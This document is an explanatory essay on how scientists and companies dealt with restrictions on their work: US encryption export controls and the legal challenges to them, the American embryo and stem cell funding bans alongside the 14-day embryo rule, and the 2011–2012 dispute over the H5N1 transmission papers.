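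The listing mattered because the United States ran two export systems. The Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and considered whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The State Department controlled munitions much more strictly and approved licences one by one. Encryption fits neither system well, since a program strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

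### What a 40-bit key protects

A cipher key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quick export approval for products with approved ciphers and keys of at most 40 bits. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that most stronger products stayed on the Munitions List unless the State Department transferred them to Commerce's control.

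A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could crack a message encrypted with such a key in a month or so by trying every possible key, which implies testing roughly 420,000 keys a second. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. That is 2^88 times as many, so the same computer would need about 2.6 × 10^25 years. A billion computers, each a million times faster, would still need about 26 billion years, nearly twice the age of the universe.

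A 40-bit limit was nevertheless a real concession by the NSA. An agency that intercepts traffic in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and even a machine a million times faster than the 1992 computer would take up to 2.6 seconds to decrypt each one. The limit therefore let the agency read the messages of any person it had picked out, but made it harder to search everybody's. A criminal or business rival with a few computers and enough time could also read a chosen person's messages.

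Public-key systems such as RSA need much longer keys, because an attacker can factor the published number instead of trying every key. The export limit for these systems was 512 bits.

### Companies comply

Most companies obeyed the export rules. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. It could have sold a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere, but two versions cost more than one, and foreign customers would have seen that theirs was inferior. Diffie and Landau conclude that the rules held back strong encryption even inside the United States, where no law restricted its use.

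Vendors told the National Research Council that they had an incentive not to complain because they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators." Judge Betty Fletcher later quoted this passage in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

Some companies moved the work abroad. RSA Security hired foreign developers to build its encryption libraries because strong encryption was easier to import than to export, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. Green adds that foreigners could easily get round the checks on downloads of the strong version of the Netscape browser. Foreign companies could also build American ciphers from the published descriptions. *Stopping Science* (1999), by Banisar, a lawyer at a privacy group, reports that many such companies had sprung up in the previous few years.

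The government offered to let companies sell stronger encryption products abroad if it could still decrypt the traffic. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher, and two federal agencies each held half of a key that could decrypt them. Nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the standard. AT&T put the chip in a telephone device, but the chip never sold well. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a flaw in its protocol.

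### FREAK and Logjam

Weakened encryption remained in software after the export rules that led to it had ended. In the 1990s, Netscape's engineers designed SSL, the system that protects connections to websites, so that a browser and a server could agree on the best encryption both supported. To serve foreign customers, they included "export-grade" options with 40-bit and 512-bit keys. TLS, the successor to SSL, kept these options.

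In 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA found an attack called FREAK. When a browser asks a server for ordinary RSA encryption, an attacker between them changes the request to export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse this key, but a bug in Apple's software and in OpenSSL, a library used by Android phones, made it accept. The attacker then factors the key and reads the traffic. Factoring took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key until someone restarted them, so one factorisation could expose many connections. According to Green's post, 36.7 per cent of 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trust still supported export-grade RSA. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax service and the NSA.

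Two months later a largely different team published Logjam, an attack on the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. A server signs the numbers it sends, but its signature does not cover which grade of encryption it has chosen, so an attacker can pass off export-grade numbers as ordinary ones. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that, among the million most popular sites, 8.4 per cent of those that used encryption were exposed. Most of these shared one of two 512-bit primes. After about a week of computation on a prime, the team needed about a minute to break a connection that used it.

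The more common of those primes had been part of the Apache web server since 2005, five years after the United States relaxed the rules that had made it necessary. Engineers who left an obsolete option on deserve some of the blame, but the option existed only because companies had complied with the rules. A weakness built into a standard is also hard to remove once millions of machines depend on that standard. Adrian later told Threatpost that the fix was not difficult, and that about 1 per cent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

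### Philip Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 the American software engineer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, without waiting for a licence. A Senate bill that year included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could obtain readable copies of messages. Zimmermann feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow, and he missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program. PGP used public-key cryptography, and later versions encrypted the messages themselves with a 128-bit cipher.

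In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann describes sending PGP to two friends in June 1991. One posted it to Peacenet, a network for political activists that was accessible worldwide. The other posted it to a Usenet discussion group and labeled it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann says he thought at the time that the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advice to readers, and the posting spread worldwide. Volunteers in several countries then helped him write version 2.0, which came out in September 1992 in about ten foreign languages.

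US Customs began a criminal investigation soon afterwards. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison or a fine of a million dollars, according to Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*. In November 1994, officials stopped Zimmermann at Dulles airport on his return from a speaking tour and questioned him without a lawyer, though he repeatedly asked for one, according to his court declaration (*Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*). Zimmermann left Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0, out of the preface to a 1995 book because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors.

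The US Attorney's office in San Jose closed the case on 11 January 1996 and gave no reason. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested that his client might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an "export" or that the export law was unconstitutional. He warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal.

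A later rule change makes the second explanation more plausible. In December 1996 the government issued rules that defined "export" to include putting encryption software on the internet without adequate precautions against its transfer abroad. Officials would have had less need to specify this if the old definition had clearly covered what Zimmermann's friends did in 1991.

It is unclear whether Zimmermann defied the law or stretched it. He published openly under his own name, but during the investigation he maintained that he had not put the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Decades later, in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so while prosecutors were trying to prove intent. That seems inconsistent with the "US only" label, though he may have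 wanted the program to spread without exporting it himself.

### The printed book and the T-shirts

Zimmermann next tried something closer to reclassification, publishing PGP as a book. The State Department had already allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained encryption code. So MIT Press printed all of PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface that a scanner could read. In January 1995 it asked the department to confirm that the export rules did not cover the book. After getting no answer, the press wrote again to say it would publish if it heard nothing within ten days. The book went on sale that March for $55.

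Foreign booksellers stocked the printed PGP source code regardless. In *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995), Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described rebuilding the program from a scanned copy. In 1997 the Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher and a group of volunteers did the same for version 5, which ran to 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. They bought the books in mid-June, took them to Norway, and after a great deal of proofreading had the scanned code on a University of Oslo website by mid-August. By then the new rules exempted printed material, although the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy had already reached a Dutch server, presumably by illegal export.

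The T-shirts printed with encryption code had a similar purpose. Opponents of the rules asked the munitions office whether they could publish the shirts. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Reason that officials never replied because a refusal would have invited a lawsuit they would lose. Gilmore was one of the campaigners, and officials may have ignored the request because they saw it as a stunt. However, the office also failed to answer a serious request from MIT Press, and Zimmermann had heard that the three agencies involved could not agree on the book.

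### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the government about his encryption program, Snuffle, before publishing it. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the input. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, so he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned any such function into a cipher. It did not include a hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

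In June 1992 Bernstein submitted Snuffle to the State Department and asked whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. After a long and fruitless correspondence he sued in 1995. That June the department conceded that it did not restrict the paper. Diffie and Landau stress that he never applied for a licence, which is consistent with the court's account that he had asked whether he needed one. Courts could almost never review a licensing decision, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) explains that a constitutional claim was about the only way to get a judge to review the rules.

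Bernstein won three times in the district court, and on 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him by two votes to one. Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, held that source code is expression, at least as cryptographers use it, because they write it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians write equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it also has some function, and pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands.

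The rules were therefore a prior restraint, like those the Justice Department's lawyers had criticised in 1978. The Supreme Court allows a licensing scheme for speech only if officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court can promptly review the decision, and the government must go to court and prove its case. The export rules met none of these conditions. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court. Fletcher limited the holding to source code and said that much software is not expressive.

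Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought almost everyone else wanted it to keep messages secret, so exporting it was more like shipping a tool than making a speech. He also observed that the rules allowed the same code in print, which suggested that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. This is a fair point about the government's motives, but it does less to justify the rules, since volunteers could scan the printed code back into a computer, so the restriction provided little security for the burden it put on authors. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, without striking them down for everyone.

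On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion after a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel. The rehearing never took place. The government issued new regulations and asked the court to treat the case as moot, and the court agreed.

Two other challengers lost in federal district court. The engineer Philip Karn wanted to export a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a book the government had cleared. Officials called the disk a defence article, and a judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996. An appeals court sent the case back when the rules changed, and he never won a ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could export his textbook, *Computers and the Law*, but needed a licence for the programs that went with it. In 1998 a judge rejected his challenge, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly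 for its function. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the government had already relaxed the rules.

### The government gives way

In December 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Foley describes this as a relaxation, but the new rules still required a licence before anyone posted source code online. They also denied encryption the exceptions available to other software, such as the one for programs that were already public.

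The dispute then moved mainly to Congress. From 1996, members introduced bills to loosen the controls, later under the name SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption). Law enforcement and intelligence agencies strongly opposed them. In 1997, Banisar reports, two House committees approved amendments that would have banned the use of encryption inside the United States without government approval. A third committee rejected a similar amendment only after intense lobbying by telephone and computer companies and civil liberties groups. The bill later died under pressure from the FBI. The two committee votes seem to contradict Diffie and Landau's claim that nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to regulate domestic use.

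The administration also tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Then details emerged about Echelon, an American and British system for intercepting satellite communications, and many Europeans concluded that it was meant for commercial spying. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted to protect their communications from American intelligence.

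In 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote. On 16 September, with the Bernstein opinion still in force, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would loosen the controls itself. He was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. By acting first, the administration also kept Congress from settling the matter by law. Under the regulations of 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products regardless of key length. The European Union dropped most of its controls in June, and in July the United States removed the licence requirement for the EU and several other allies.

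### How much defiance achieved

In his 2021 anniversary statement, Zimmermann says that PGP started a decade of conflict that ended with Western democracies dropping their restrictions, which he calls "a triumph of activism". This is the popular version of events, and part of it is certainly true. The investigation made PGP famous, and the software's worldwide spread showed that the rules could not keep a free program inside the country. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told him in 2004 that the agency had been especially worried that PGP's published code would teach many people to write encryption software.

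The timing makes it hard to credit PGP with the reversal of US export controls. PGP was circulating worldwide by 1992, but the controls stayed in place for more than seven years after that. Diffie and Landau do not mention PGP in their explanation of the reversal. They give most weight to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. They also cite open-source software, to which foreign programmers could easily add encryption after export, and the Pentagon's wish to save money by buying commercial products that were secure enough to use. PGP may have contributed indirectly, as an early example of how hard free software is to control. But the government gave way when a bill backed by industry was about to reach the House floor, and companies with foreign competitors had far more influence there than Zimmermann did.

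No ruling that struck down the export rules survived long enough to bind the government. The courts influenced policy mainly because officials feared that the Supreme Court would eventually hold the rules unconstitutional, a danger the new regulations removed. Bernstein's lawsuit probably did more to change the rules than PGP, because a judgment in his favour would have applied to everyone. Suing also carried less personal risk than releasing PGP, since Bernstein had published nothing that could send him to prison.

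The rules also worked for longer than popular accounts suggest. Banisar, an opponent of the controls, conceded that the agencies had delayed the widespread adoption of encryption for over twenty years. Diffie and Landau say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Both estimates probably overstate the effect of the controls, since few people outside banks and governments wanted encryption before the 1980s, and nobody can tell how much low demand contributed. The fairest test is the 1990s, when millions of people came online and wanted it. For most of that decade a determined user could get PGP, while ordinary customers got whatever the software companies could export. Gilmore similarly says that the campaigners won the right to publish strong encryption and put it in mass-market software, but did not get it into widespread use at the time.

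People who defied the export rules therefore made strong encryption available to anyone who looked for it. Everyone else used software from a fairly small number of companies that followed the rules, and the government needed only those companies to obey.

### Controls that remain

The rules of 2000 settled most of the dispute but kept some export controls. Companies still had to submit products for a one-time technical review, although they could ship to the EU and the other favoured countries without waiting for it. Custom products and equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, and selling them to foreign governments could still require a licence. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems are the main target of American signals intelligence, so the government kept the controls it valued most.

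People who published encryption source code online had to notify the government. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped that requirement for published code that uses standard cryptography, but kept it for non-standard methods. Licence requirements for embargoed countries remain. The department now also uses its export rules to control AI chips and models.

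## Embryo and stem cell research under funding bans and the 14-day rule

American restrictions on research with human embryos have mostly applied only to federal money, so scientists who found another funder could legally continue. A separate rule, which many countries have written into law, bars researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. For decades the rule did not limit their work, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long.

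### How the United States stopped funding embryo research

In the late 1970s, federal rules let the health department fund IVF research only after a national Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board found some of this research acceptable in 1979, but the department never adopted its recommendations. In 1980 the government gave the board's budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics, and the board closed. The rule requiring its review stayed in force, so officials could not approve any project. Cook-Deegan calls this a ban, though people often called it a de facto moratorium.

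In June 1993, Congress ended the de facto moratorium on federal funding for embryo research. *Human Embryo Research* (Stith-Coleman 1998) describes what followed. NIH asked a panel of 19 experts which projects it should fund, and in September 1994 the panel recommended paying for some embryo research, including, in rare cases, the creation of embryos for research. NIH's advisory committee accepted the report on 2 December, and the same day President Clinton told NIH not to pay for creating embryos. NIH was still working on guidelines for research with surplus embryos from fertility clinics when Congress banned funding on 26 January 1996.

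This ban, called the Dickey–Wicker amendment after two Republican congressmen, is a rider to the annual health spending bill that Congress has renewed every year. It bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what the rules allow for fetuses in the womb. Privately funded work remained legal.

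By 1998 the United States had more than 300 IVF clinics, which did most of the country's embryo research. They mainly wanted to make treatment succeed more often, since only 14 per cent of cycles led to a live birth. They had to rely on surplus embryos donated by couples, and many of these embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

Jamie Grifo of New York University worked on testing embryos for inherited diseases before implantation. A doctor removes one or two cells from an embryo of 8 to 16 cells, tests their DNA and transfers only unaffected embryos to the womb. Grifo paid for his research with fees from his clinic. In Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998), he said he avoided publicity for the work to prevent a backlash from anti-abortion groups.

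Mark Hughes, a pioneer of the same technique, tried to combine it with a federal job at NIH. He also worked at Georgetown University and had sat on the 1994 panel. NIH cut ties with him in autumn 1996, and newspapers reported this in January 1997. According to NIH, he had used its equipment and research fellows to test DNA from embryos. Hughes defended the work by reclassifying it, saying that his laboratory analysed DNA and did not experiment on embryos. He left for Wayne State University in Detroit and continued the testing with private money.

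The February after the story broke, a letter reminded university officials responsible for federal grants of the ban (NIH, *Directive on Human Embryo Research*, 1997). Hughes lost his position because federal and private resources had mixed, which Grifo had avoided.

### Stem cells and the limit of August 2001

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can divide indefinitely and turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtain these cells by taking apart an embryo a few days old. Because of this, Thomson could not use federal money and relied on funding from Geron, a biotechnology company. Cells from one embryo can grow into a line that laboratories share for years.

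This raised the question of whether NIH could fund experiments on the cells if somebody else had paid to destroy the embryo. The health department's lawyers thought it could, because the cells could not themselves develop into a person. Harold Varmus, the NIH director, told senators that the amendment did not apply because stem cells "are not embryos". BioCentury's *Lawmakers fire back at Varmus* (1999) reports that the argument energised opponents. NIH issued guidelines on this basis in August 2000 and scheduled a meeting for April 2001 to review the first applications, but the new Bush administration cancelled it.

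On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing embryonic stem cell lines. He reasoned that the life-or-death decision had already been made for the embryos used to create them. His policy was stricter than the NIH guidelines, but it led to the first federal grants for this research. Bush spoke of more than sixty eligible lines. According to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006), only 21 were available five years later. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which complicated their use in patients, and a study of nine lines had found serious abnormalities as the lines aged.

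### Private laboratories, state money and moves abroad

Some scientists raised private money. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard used private funds to derive 17 new stem cell lines, which it announced in 2004 and shared with other laboratories. Harvard founded a stem cell institute the same year, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. UCSF received $16 million from Ray Dolby, the founder of Dolby Laboratories, and $5 million from Andy Grove, a co-founder of Intel.

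Scientists who held federal grants generally could not study unapproved lines in buildings or with equipment that NIH had paid for, even if private money funded the research. They could either document every shared expense or build a second laboratory. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran UCSF's stem cell institute, said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that scrupulous accounting was possible but "would be a nightmare to do". UCSF decided to build a second laboratory. The policy also deterred some research that it did not forbid. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other projects.

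Supporters of stem cell research in California put Proposition 71 to the voters, who passed it in November 2004 by 59 per cent to 41. It committed the state to borrow about $3 billion over ten years for the research. Lawsuits delayed the bonds, and the new agency did not make its first grants, of $12.1 million, until April 2006. That July Bush vetoed a bill to loosen the federal policy, and the next day Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered a $150 million state loan to the agency. New Jersey, Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland also set up programmes, while states such as Louisiana and South Dakota restricted embryo research.

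A few scientists went abroad. The best known was Roger Pedersen, who left UCSF for Britain in 2001 and gave political uncertainty as a main reason. He decided to go before Bush announced his policy, though people often cite the move as a result of it.

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, looked for evidence beyond such anecdotes. In the autumn of 2005 he sent an online survey to 1,033 American stem cell scientists, including those who worked with adult cells, and got 365 usable replies. He sent a similar survey to members of two societies in less contentious fields, and 1,029 replied.

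Among scientists who ran laboratories, those working on stem cells were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the previous year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to excerpts from a paper in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About a third of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11 per cent for the other group.

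Job offers do not show that anyone moved, and universities may recruit scientists in a fashionable field regardless of the law. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes the paper's warning that there were too few foreign offers to support firm conclusions. Levine's other results are better evidence that policy mattered. About 34 per cent of stem cell laboratory heads thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent of other laboratory heads. After adjusting for age, tenure and other factors, Levine found that working in a restrictive state raised a stem cell scientist's likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. But when he asked laboratory heads which factor would matter most in a move, 37 per cent chose the network of collaborators and only 15 per cent chose state funding.

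### What happened to American research

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern give the most careful estimate of the policy's effect on output. They started from 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had identified as important. To measure follow-up research, they counted the papers citing these in each year up to 2007, with American and foreign papers counted separately.

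American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so a falling share would not prove that the policy was responsible. The economists therefore made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It had also emerged in 1998, with Americans among its pioneers, but faced no funding restriction. In simplified form, with R standing for the number of American citations divided by the number of foreign ones, their measure of the effect is:

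(R for stem cells after the policy ÷ R for stem cells before) ÷ (R for RNA interference after ÷ R for RNA interference before)

A result of 1 would mean that American stem cell research had kept up as well as American research on RNA interference. The estimate for 2002 and 2003 was about 0.41, a shortfall of 59 per cent. The shortfall was 29 per cent for 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 American output was no longer statistically distinguishable from foreign output.

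Over the whole period, output fell by about 33 per cent at the 25 leading American universities and by 46 per cent at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only partly. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards. Very little state money had arrived when the rebound began, so private donations and foreign collaborators are more likely to have started it.

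Output had already fallen by half in 2001, probably too early for Bush's August speech to be the cause, since papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and they acknowledge that uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have caused some of the later decline too.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications up to 2010 and reached a more reassuring conclusion. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research. Both results can be true because scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's, so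 a slump in the early 2000s hardly affects the decade's total. Vakili and colleagues also cite evidence that American work on deriving new lines, which the policy targeted most directly, did decline.

Ten countries with tighter laws or stronger cultural opposition, including Germany, Italy and Japan, together produced 11 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. These countries differ from the United States in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that a legal ban suppresses more research than a funding condition does in a country with rich universities and donors.

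### The reversal and the Sherley injunction

President Obama lifted Bush's limit on 9 March 2009. NIH then agreed to fund research on lines derived from surplus IVF embryos whose donors had consented, and approved the first new lines that December. Scientists still needed private or state money to derive the lines because Dickey–Wicker remained in force.

Two researchers who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the new policy. They argued that it violated the amendment and made them compete with embryonic stem cell projects for grants. Unlike Daniel Bernstein and the other scientists who challenged encryption rules, they wanted tighter restrictions. In *Sherley v. Sebelius*, on 23 August 2010, Judge Royce Lamberth in Washington ordered the government to stop funding embryonic stem cell research. He held that deriving the cells and experimenting on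 them were parts of the same research, so embryos "are destroyed" in every such project. His reading would have ruled out even the grants that Bush had allowed.

NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments with the cells. An appeals court suspended Lamberth's order 17 days after he issued it, and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority thought Congress's use of the present tense left room for NIH's view that the amendment did not cover embryos destroyed earlier. Lamberth then ruled for the government, and in January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Varmus's 1999 argument had survived, but the case had shown that a judge could suddenly reject a funding agency's reading of a definition after laboratories had hired staff and started experiments.

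### The 14-day rule

The first baby conceived by IVF was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock how to regulate the new techniques. Its 1984 report recommended allowing licensed research on human embryos, but only up to 14 days after fertilisation. The American Ethics Advisory Board had suggested the same limit in 1979.

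The committee chose this point because of the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks the future axis of the body. Until about then an embryo can split into twins, so it is not yet clearly one individual. This did not convince people who believe that a human being exists from fertilisation, and some members of the committee opposed all embryo research. Warnock defended the fixed number largely on practical grounds, since a law needs a limit that everyone can understand and an inspector can check.

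Britain wrote the 14-day limit into law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research but cannot license anyone to keep an embryo past day 14 or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Keeping an embryo longer is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. Canada, Australia and Sweden also have statutory limits. In the United States and China the limit is set by guidelines, and no American federal law prohibits a privately funded laboratory from exceeding it.

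No scientist is known to have broken the 14-day rule, unlike the Chinese ban on editing embryos for birth, which has been broken. Until 2016 this was weak evidence of restraint, because embryos seldom survived in a dish much beyond a week, about when they would normally implant in the womb. That May, teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported keeping embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped their experiments before the limit. The Cambridge scientists could have gone to prison for continuing past 14 days, whereas those in New York would have broken only professional guidelines, so the New York team's decision to stop is better evidence that the voluntary rule works.

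The experiments prompted calls to change the limit. Supporters of an extension point out that the main tissues and first organs begin to form in the weeks after day 14. Many miscarriages and birth defects may start then, but scientists can rarely observe this stage. From about day 28 they can study tissue donated after abortions, so many reformers propose 28 days as the new limit.

Opponents object that scientists accepted the rule when it did not restrict their work and want to change it now that it does. That makes any replacement look temporary too. The objection is serious because the limit was meant to reassure people who doubted that scientists would restrain themselves. But it does not show that 14 days is the right limit, and Warnock's committee accepted that the choice of day was partly arbitrary.

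In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from the list of prohibited activities in its guidelines. The society called for public discussion in each country and said that a specialised review could consider individual proposals where the public and the law supported the work. The change did not alter the British act or other national laws.

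### Embryo models

Scientists have also found a way to study this period without embryos. Stem cells can assemble themselves in a dish into structures that resemble an early embryo, with no egg or sperm. In 2021 several groups made models of the stage just before implantation, and in 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described one that resembled a human embryo at day 14. None is known to be capable of becoming a baby. Researchers can make the models in large numbers and alter them freely, but they are useful only so far as they resemble real embryos, and a closer resemblance makes it harder to argue that the embryo rules should not apply.

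Regulators have answered that question differently. In 2021 Australia's embryo research regulator decided that models a Monash University team had made from reprogrammed skin cells counted as embryos under Australian law, so the work needed a licence. British law refers to embryos and does not clearly cover the models. The US funding ban, as quoted by NIH, covers any organism derived "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means" from human gametes or diploid cells, which have the usual two sets of chromosomes. Stem cells are diploid, so whether the ban covers a given model may depend on whether officials consider it an organism.

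The stem cell society's 2021 guidelines required stricter review for models of the whole embryo than for models of only some of its parts. Researchers found the two kinds hard to tell apart, and the society dropped the distinction in 2025. It now asks for oversight of all three-dimensional models, with a scientific justification and a defined end point for each experiment. It forbids putting a model into a human or animal womb, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive. British researchers adopted a voluntary code in 2024 that also forbids transfer to a womb. The code sets no single time limit for all models, and an oversight committee considers each project.

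The HFEA has recommended extending the British limit for real embryos to 28 days and bringing embryo models under statutory regulation. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, also recommended 28 days in 2023. Only Parliament can change the British limit, which is still 14 days in 2026.

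## The bird flu papers: a voluntary pause and a disputed publication licence, 2011–2015

In January 2012 a group of flu researchers set a limit on their own work, after two laboratories had done the experiments that caused the alarm. The embryologists who stopped short of day 14 in 2016, by contrast, followed a limit that other people had set decades earlier.

The experiments concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that people occasionally catch from infected birds but rarely pass to one another. More than half of the people with confirmed infections had died, but Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that the true death rate is probably much lower because this figure leaves out unconfirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University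 of Tokyo each produced modified H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets because their airways resemble ours, so the results suggested that H5N1 could evolve to cause a human pandemic. NIH had paid for both studies.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September and joked that someone had persuaded him to do "something really, really stupid". Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped write a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board. Van der Bruggen says that Fouchier used the code when he began the project and was convinced that the work complied. He thinks such a code can prompt scientists to think about a risk but cannot settle whether they should do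 a particular experiment.

### The request to withhold the methods

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which in October passed it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts that advises the US government. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of both papers but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The White House science adviser, John Holdren, later told a congressman that the board had never before recommended holding back part of a paper, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012).

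The board could only advise. The editors of both journals worried about keeping the details from researchers who needed them to protect the public. Federal officials looked for a way to send the full papers only to selected scientists, but Holdren reported serious legal and procedural obstacles. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, which Fouchier and Kawaoka attended, recommended publishing the papers in full. NIH's director warned the board that withholding methods might endanger a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses, because countries that supply samples expect to benefit from the research.

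On 30 March the board reversed itself after reviewing revised manuscripts. It backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority cited new evidence that knowing about specific mutations could improve disease surveillance. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could still enable misuse in the near term, and that surveillance was too weak to catch such a virus in time. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, infers that the revisions mainly changed some terminology and stressed the benefits more. If so, the board approved much the same methods it had wanted to withhold in December.

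### The voluntary pause

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still in dispute, both journals published a letter announcing a 60-day pause. Richards, in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*, counted 39 signatories, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and many of the other leading flu researchers. They agreed not to try to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and to stop experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

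The signatories said they were pausing to explain the benefits of the research clearly and to give governments and organisations time to discuss how to handle it. They did not concede that the work had been unsafe. The Independent quoted them describing the public's worry as "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the pause "a really good idea", according to TheBlaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012).

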